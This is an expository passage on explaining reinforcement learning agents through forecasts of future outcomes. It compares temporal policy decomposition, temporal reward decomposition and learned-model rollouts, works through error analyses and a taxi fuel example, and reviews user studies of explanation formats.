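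Suppose a self-driving taxi avoids a road because it was closed during training, though it has since reopened. The taxi takes the detour because it expects a closure. A simulation with current traffic would predict a quick trip down the road, which wouldn't explain the detour. An engineer looking for the fault needs to know what the agent expected, but a passenger deciding whether to overrule the taxi needs a forecast of what will happen.

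For the cart-pole, Yau and colleagues divided the continuous states into 162 groups, so the agent can't tell apart the states within a group. A simulation from one exact state gives the same path every time, but the belief map spreads over many states. The researchers attribute this mismatch to the agent's coarse view of a chaotic system. The simulation is right for this particular run, while the map averages over the different runs that look the same to the agent at the start.

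A belief map adds up visits over time, so it doesn't show when they will happen. The full table is also large, since 162 groups and two actions give 324 state-action pairs and about 105,000 entries. Yau and colleagues consider the method best suited to small problems that are easy to visualise.

### The case against learned models

Ruggeri and colleagues want forecasts that include the timing, and they reject learned models as a source for four reasons.

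Their main objection is that errors compound. Evidence from robots and games shows that how much they compound depends on the system and the horizon. Five-step rollouts worked well in Sokoban, but MuZero's model was least accurate for action sequences the agent rarely chose. The objection is therefore strongest for long forecasts of unusual actions, which are often needed when a user asks why the agent didn't do something else.

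They also object, correctly, that there is no formula for propagating uncertainty through a neural network. But an explanation doesn't need one, because we can estimate the probability of an event from the fraction of rollouts in which it occurs.

They argue against sampling because a limited number of rollouts covers only a few of the possible futures. This is a serious problem when estimating a full state distribution in many dimensions, but a few thousand rollouts are enough to estimate the probability of a single event with a small sampling error.

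Finally, they consider PILCO's approximations unsafe for explanations, and the example of the fallen pole supports this view. But this is an argument against forcing every forecast into a Gaussian, which methods that use particles don't do.

Together, the four points justify checking a model's predictions at the horizon and for the actions in question, but they don't show that every learned model will fail the check.

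### Temporal policy decomposition

Ruggeri and colleagues propose an alternative called temporal policy decomposition, which estimates an expected future outcome for each step. This outcome is the expected value of a chosen quantity exactly $h$ steps after the action. The quantity can be a reward, or it can be 1 if an event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, in which case the expected value is the event's probability.

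The method builds on fixed-horizon temporal difference learning, which De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, developed from an idea that Sutton had described in 1988 but not tested. Let $c_0$ be the immediate outcome of the action and $c_t$ the outcome $t$ steps later. The fixed-horizon value adds up the outcomes as far as step $h$:

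$$Q_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \dots + \gamma^h c_h\big].$$

After each recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ with immediate outcome $c$, the method updates every horizon:

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow Q_h(s,a) + \alpha\Big[c + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_{h-1}(s',a') - Q_h(s,a)\Big].$$

For $h = 0$, nothing follows the immediate outcome, so $Q_{-1}$ is zero. The next action $a'$ comes from the policy we want to explain, even if the recorded agent did something else. The data can therefore come from a different policy, and the first action can be one that the explained policy would never choose. This lets us compare the agent's choice with a foil.

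Subtracting neighbouring horizons leaves only the outcome at step $h$:

$$F_h(s,a) = \frac{Q_h(s,a) - Q_{h-1}(s,a)}{\gamma^h}.$$

De Asis and colleagues had already pointed out that this difference isolates the reward at a single step, but their aim was to make learning stable. An ordinary value function bootstraps from itself, and with a neural network and data from another policy, this feedback can make the estimates grow without limit. In the fixed-horizon version, each horizon learns from a shorter one, and the chain ends at a value that is known to be zero. They make this argument for horizons that don't share weights. A drawback is that memory and computation grow with the number of horizons.

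### Ten units of fuel or nine

Ruggeri and colleagues illustrate their explanations with the taxi at fuel levels of 10 and 9. In a simplified version that shows why one unit of fuel can matter, the passenger is on board, the destination is seven cells away, and the gas station is two cells away in the opposite direction. As before, each move fails with probability 0.1.

With ten units of fuel, a taxi that drives straight on runs out only if at least four of ten attempts fail, and the probability of that is 1.3 per cent. With nine units, three failures are enough, and the probability rises to 5.3 per cent. A taxi that runs out of fuel loses 100 points and misses the 20 points for the drop-off, so the expected loss is about 1.5 points with ten units and 6.4 with nine. The extra moves needed to drive to the gas station and back lose about 4.4 points. Under the best policy, the taxi therefore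 drives straight on with ten units and refuels first with nine.

The expected future outcomes are more informative than the values alone, from which a passenger would learn only that refuelling is better by about 2 points with nine units of fuel.

| Step | Straight on: arrives | Straight on: runs dry | Refuel first: refuels | Refuel first: arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
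| 4 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| 7 | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 13% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

The passenger can see that the detour delays arrival by about five steps and removes a 5.3 per cent risk of being stranded at step 9. An explanation based on the most likely path would have shown only the delay.

The taxi can run out of fuel only once, so we can add the probabilities for each step to get the overall risk. For events that can happen repeatedly, such as being stuck in traffic, the sum gives the expected number of occurrences, and the probabilities for each step don't show whether the delays tend to occur together.

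The designer also has to choose the outcomes before training. If a passenger later asks about a school on the route, the method needs a new set of estimates, while the passenger could get the answer from a rollout immediately. On a grid with 1,050 states and seven actions, each outcome needs about 228,000 table entries to cover 31 horizons.

### How accurate the estimates were

Ruggeri and colleagues tested a tabular version of the method on the taxi task, with a learning rate of 0.1, a horizon of 30 and no discounting. The estimates had mean squared errors of about 0.0001 or lower relative to the true values, but the largest errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for the actions the policy chooses and from 0.21 to 0.78 for other actions.

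A low average error is weak evidence that the worst errors are small here, because most events are almost impossible at most steps and so are easy to predict. If one estimate in 10,000 gives a probability of 0 to an event that is certain, and the rest are exact, the mean squared error is 0.0001. An error of 0.78 in an event's probability could turn 90 per cent into 12 per cent. The errors are also largest for the actions that serve as foils.

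Part of the error may come from the learning rate. If the learning rate stays at 0.1, each estimate is a weighted average that favors recent observations and is about as precise as a plain average of 19 observations. The estimated probability that a single move fails keeps fluctuating around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.07, however long training lasts. With a table of counts, the standard deviation falls below 0.01 after 1,000 moves.

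Ruggeri and colleagues also report a cascade of underestimates. Each horizon learns from the one before, so an estimate that is too low at one horizon lowers the target for the next. To calculate the effect, suppose an event is certain to happen $h$ steps after an action and all estimates start at zero. In each pass, we update every state on the path once from the previous pass's estimates. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimated probability after $n$ passes equals the chance of getting at least $h+1$ heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads 10 per cent of the time.

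| Passes | Event after 10 steps | Event after 20 steps | Event after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

After 200 passes, the estimates for step 10 are nearly perfect, but the event at step 30 seems almost impossible. A reader can't tell this error from a correct forecast that nothing will happen.

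Estimates for a foil are also too low if the agent has rarely tried that action. After only ten tries, they are on average 65 per cent of the true values at every horizon, even if all the later estimates are correct. A crash with a probability of 50 per cent would appear as 33 per cent, which makes the foil look safer than it is and the agent's caution look less justified.

### What subtraction and discounting do to the errors

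The formula for $F_h$ divides by $\gamma^h$. With a discount of 0.95, dividing by $0.95^{30}$ multiplies an error by 4.7. If two networks estimate $Q_{30}$ and $Q_{29}$ with independent errors of 0.02, their difference has an error of 0.028, which the division raises to 0.13. If neighbouring horizons share a network, their estimates may have similar errors, which would partly cancel in the subtraction.

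This didn't affect the reported test, which had no discounting. In a table, it wouldn't have mattered anyway. If we subtract the update rule for horizon $h-1$ from the rule for horizon $h$ and divide by $\gamma^h$, the discount disappears:

$$F_h(s,a) \leftarrow F_h(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, F_{h-1}(s',a') - F_h(s,a)\Big].$$

For $h = 0$, the target is the immediate outcome. As long as the estimates for all horizons start at zero and learn from the same transitions, the errors in the differences shrink by the same factor by which the division enlarges them.

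The rule also shows that we can learn the expected outcomes directly, without the subtraction, even from another policy's data. An earlier method for Atari games already did this, although Ruggeri and colleagues say it isn't possible.

### Does direct learning avoid compounding error?

The target for $F_h$ contains $F_{h-1}$, so errors can still build up during training, as they do in a gamma-model. In a table, direct learning and a learned one-step model even lead to the same result. Suppose we go through a fixed set of recorded transitions again and again, with a learning rate that gradually falls to zero. The estimates settle where

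$$F_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, F_{h-1}(s',a'),$$

where $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the share of the recorded attempts that led to $s'$. This is what we would get by counting transitions and applying the exact rule to the resulting model. If the data contain too few traffic delays, both methods underestimate the risk of running dry by the same amount.

The comparison is less clear-cut for neural networks. Suppose the outcome lies between 0 and 1, and the network for each horizon fits its target to within $\delta$. The error of $F_h$ is then at most $(h+1)\delta$, which grows as fast as the additive bound for rollouts. With $\delta = 0.01$, the error can reach 0.31 at step 30. If we subtract two fixed-horizon values without discounting, the bound rises to 0.61.

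Direct learning has one advantage over rollouts, which is that the next state $s'$ in the training target always comes from recorded data. The network therefore never receives a faulty prediction as input, such as a target with two bullseyes or a player who has faded from the screen. However, the data may not cover the action that the policy takes in that state.

Using longer recorded stretches can shorten the chain of learned estimates. In a version that De Asis and colleagues describe, the target combines the real outcomes of the next $n$ steps with a learned estimate for the remaining steps. With $n = 5$, a 30-step forecast relies on a chain of six estimates instead of 30. But subtracting each forecast from the next longer one then gives only the total for each block of five steps, and the recorded actions must be those of the policy we want to explain.

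Ruggeri and colleagues didn't compare their method with a learned model, so their experiment doesn't show which is more accurate on the same data. They also didn't test it with neural networks, although their argument against learned models is based on problems too large for tables.

### Predicting the next forty rewards

The earlier method is Temporal Reward Decomposition, introduced in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024). It changes the agent's value network to output the expected reward for each of the next $N$ steps, plus one number for all later rewards. The training target is the reward the agent received, followed by the network's own predictions for the next state, shifted one place later and discounted.

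In one example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount of 0.95, the values of the two actions are 3.26 and 3.52, which look similar. Listing the discounted rewards by time step gives [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26] for the chest and [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81] for the coins, which shows that the drone prefers the coins because most of them come sooner.

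Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The retrained agents scored about as well as the originals, and training ran about 10 per cent slower. In one Space Invaders scene, the agent predicted rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead with high confidence but spread its predictions of later rewards over several steps, as we would expect if the timing becomes less certain further ahead.

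The agent chooses its actions by adding up the list of expected rewards, so the list reflects its decisions more faithfully than an estimate learned separately after training, as in temporal policy decomposition. It is less clear whether the expected rewards are accurate. Towers and colleagues checked that the sums came close to the original agents' values, but not that each expected reward was right. A sum can be correct when the timing is wrong, because without discounting it is the same whether the agent expects a reward at step 10 or step 30.

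Their method covers only rewards. Salomonsson's thesis builds on temporal policy decomposition by predicting the whole distribution of an outcome at each step. For a quantity such as the remaining fuel, this can distinguish a certain five units from an even chance of ten or none. It adds nothing for a single event, whose probability already gives the whole distribution. He tested the method on the cart-pole and on adjusting the tilt of simulated mobile-network antennas, and reports control performance comparable to standard methods. By itself, such a distribution covers aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty.

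*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Optimization* (Ruggeri, 2025), a thesis that includes temporal policy decomposition, also targets mobile networks. Network operators want to know what changing an antenna's angle will do before they trust an agent to change it.

*TalkToAgent* (2025), a system in which language models answer questions about a reinforcement learning agent, still simulates the most probable trajectory to break a value down over time, as van der Waa and colleagues did. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 31 works and calls explanation by expected outcomes the least common way of explaining an action.

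### Do people understand the agent better?

Ruggeri and colleagues didn't test their explanations on users, but *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for a similar format. In that study, 100 participants tried to identify a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal. The agent had learned to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would give 25 per cent correct answers.

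| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from the agent's training | 53.0% |
| Chart and summary of the next 40 expected rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the image that influenced the action | 22.5% |

The expected rewards helped mainly with one goal. Participants recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5 per cent of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative expected rewards. For the other three goals, they averaged about 30 per cent. Towers and colleagues conclude that only the videos did better than guessing. Towers's 2025 thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, is more positive, describing the explanations about the future as significantly more effective than the others.

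The videos show what the agent once did in a similar situation, so they contain no forecasting errors. They also show the whole scene, whereas a list of rewards leaves out everything that earns no points. A list that included events such as "eats a ghost" might have done better, and temporal policy decomposition could produce one.

Participants were often overconfident, and when they based their answers on the expected rewards, their confidence had no clear relation to their accuracy. How easy they found an explanation didn't predict their accuracy either. A user's impression that an explanation makes sense is therefore poor evidence that it has worked.

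Showing only the differences between the agent's choice and the foil may not help. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked participants to predict an agent's next move in a maze from a decision tree. Some trees described the agent's full policy, and others described only where it differed from a simple policy that the participants had memorised. The full descriptions generally worked better when they were the same length as the contrastive ones or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. Although the study tested descriptions of a policy rather than forecasts of its consequences, it is a reason to show a passenger the expected outcomes of both routes in full.
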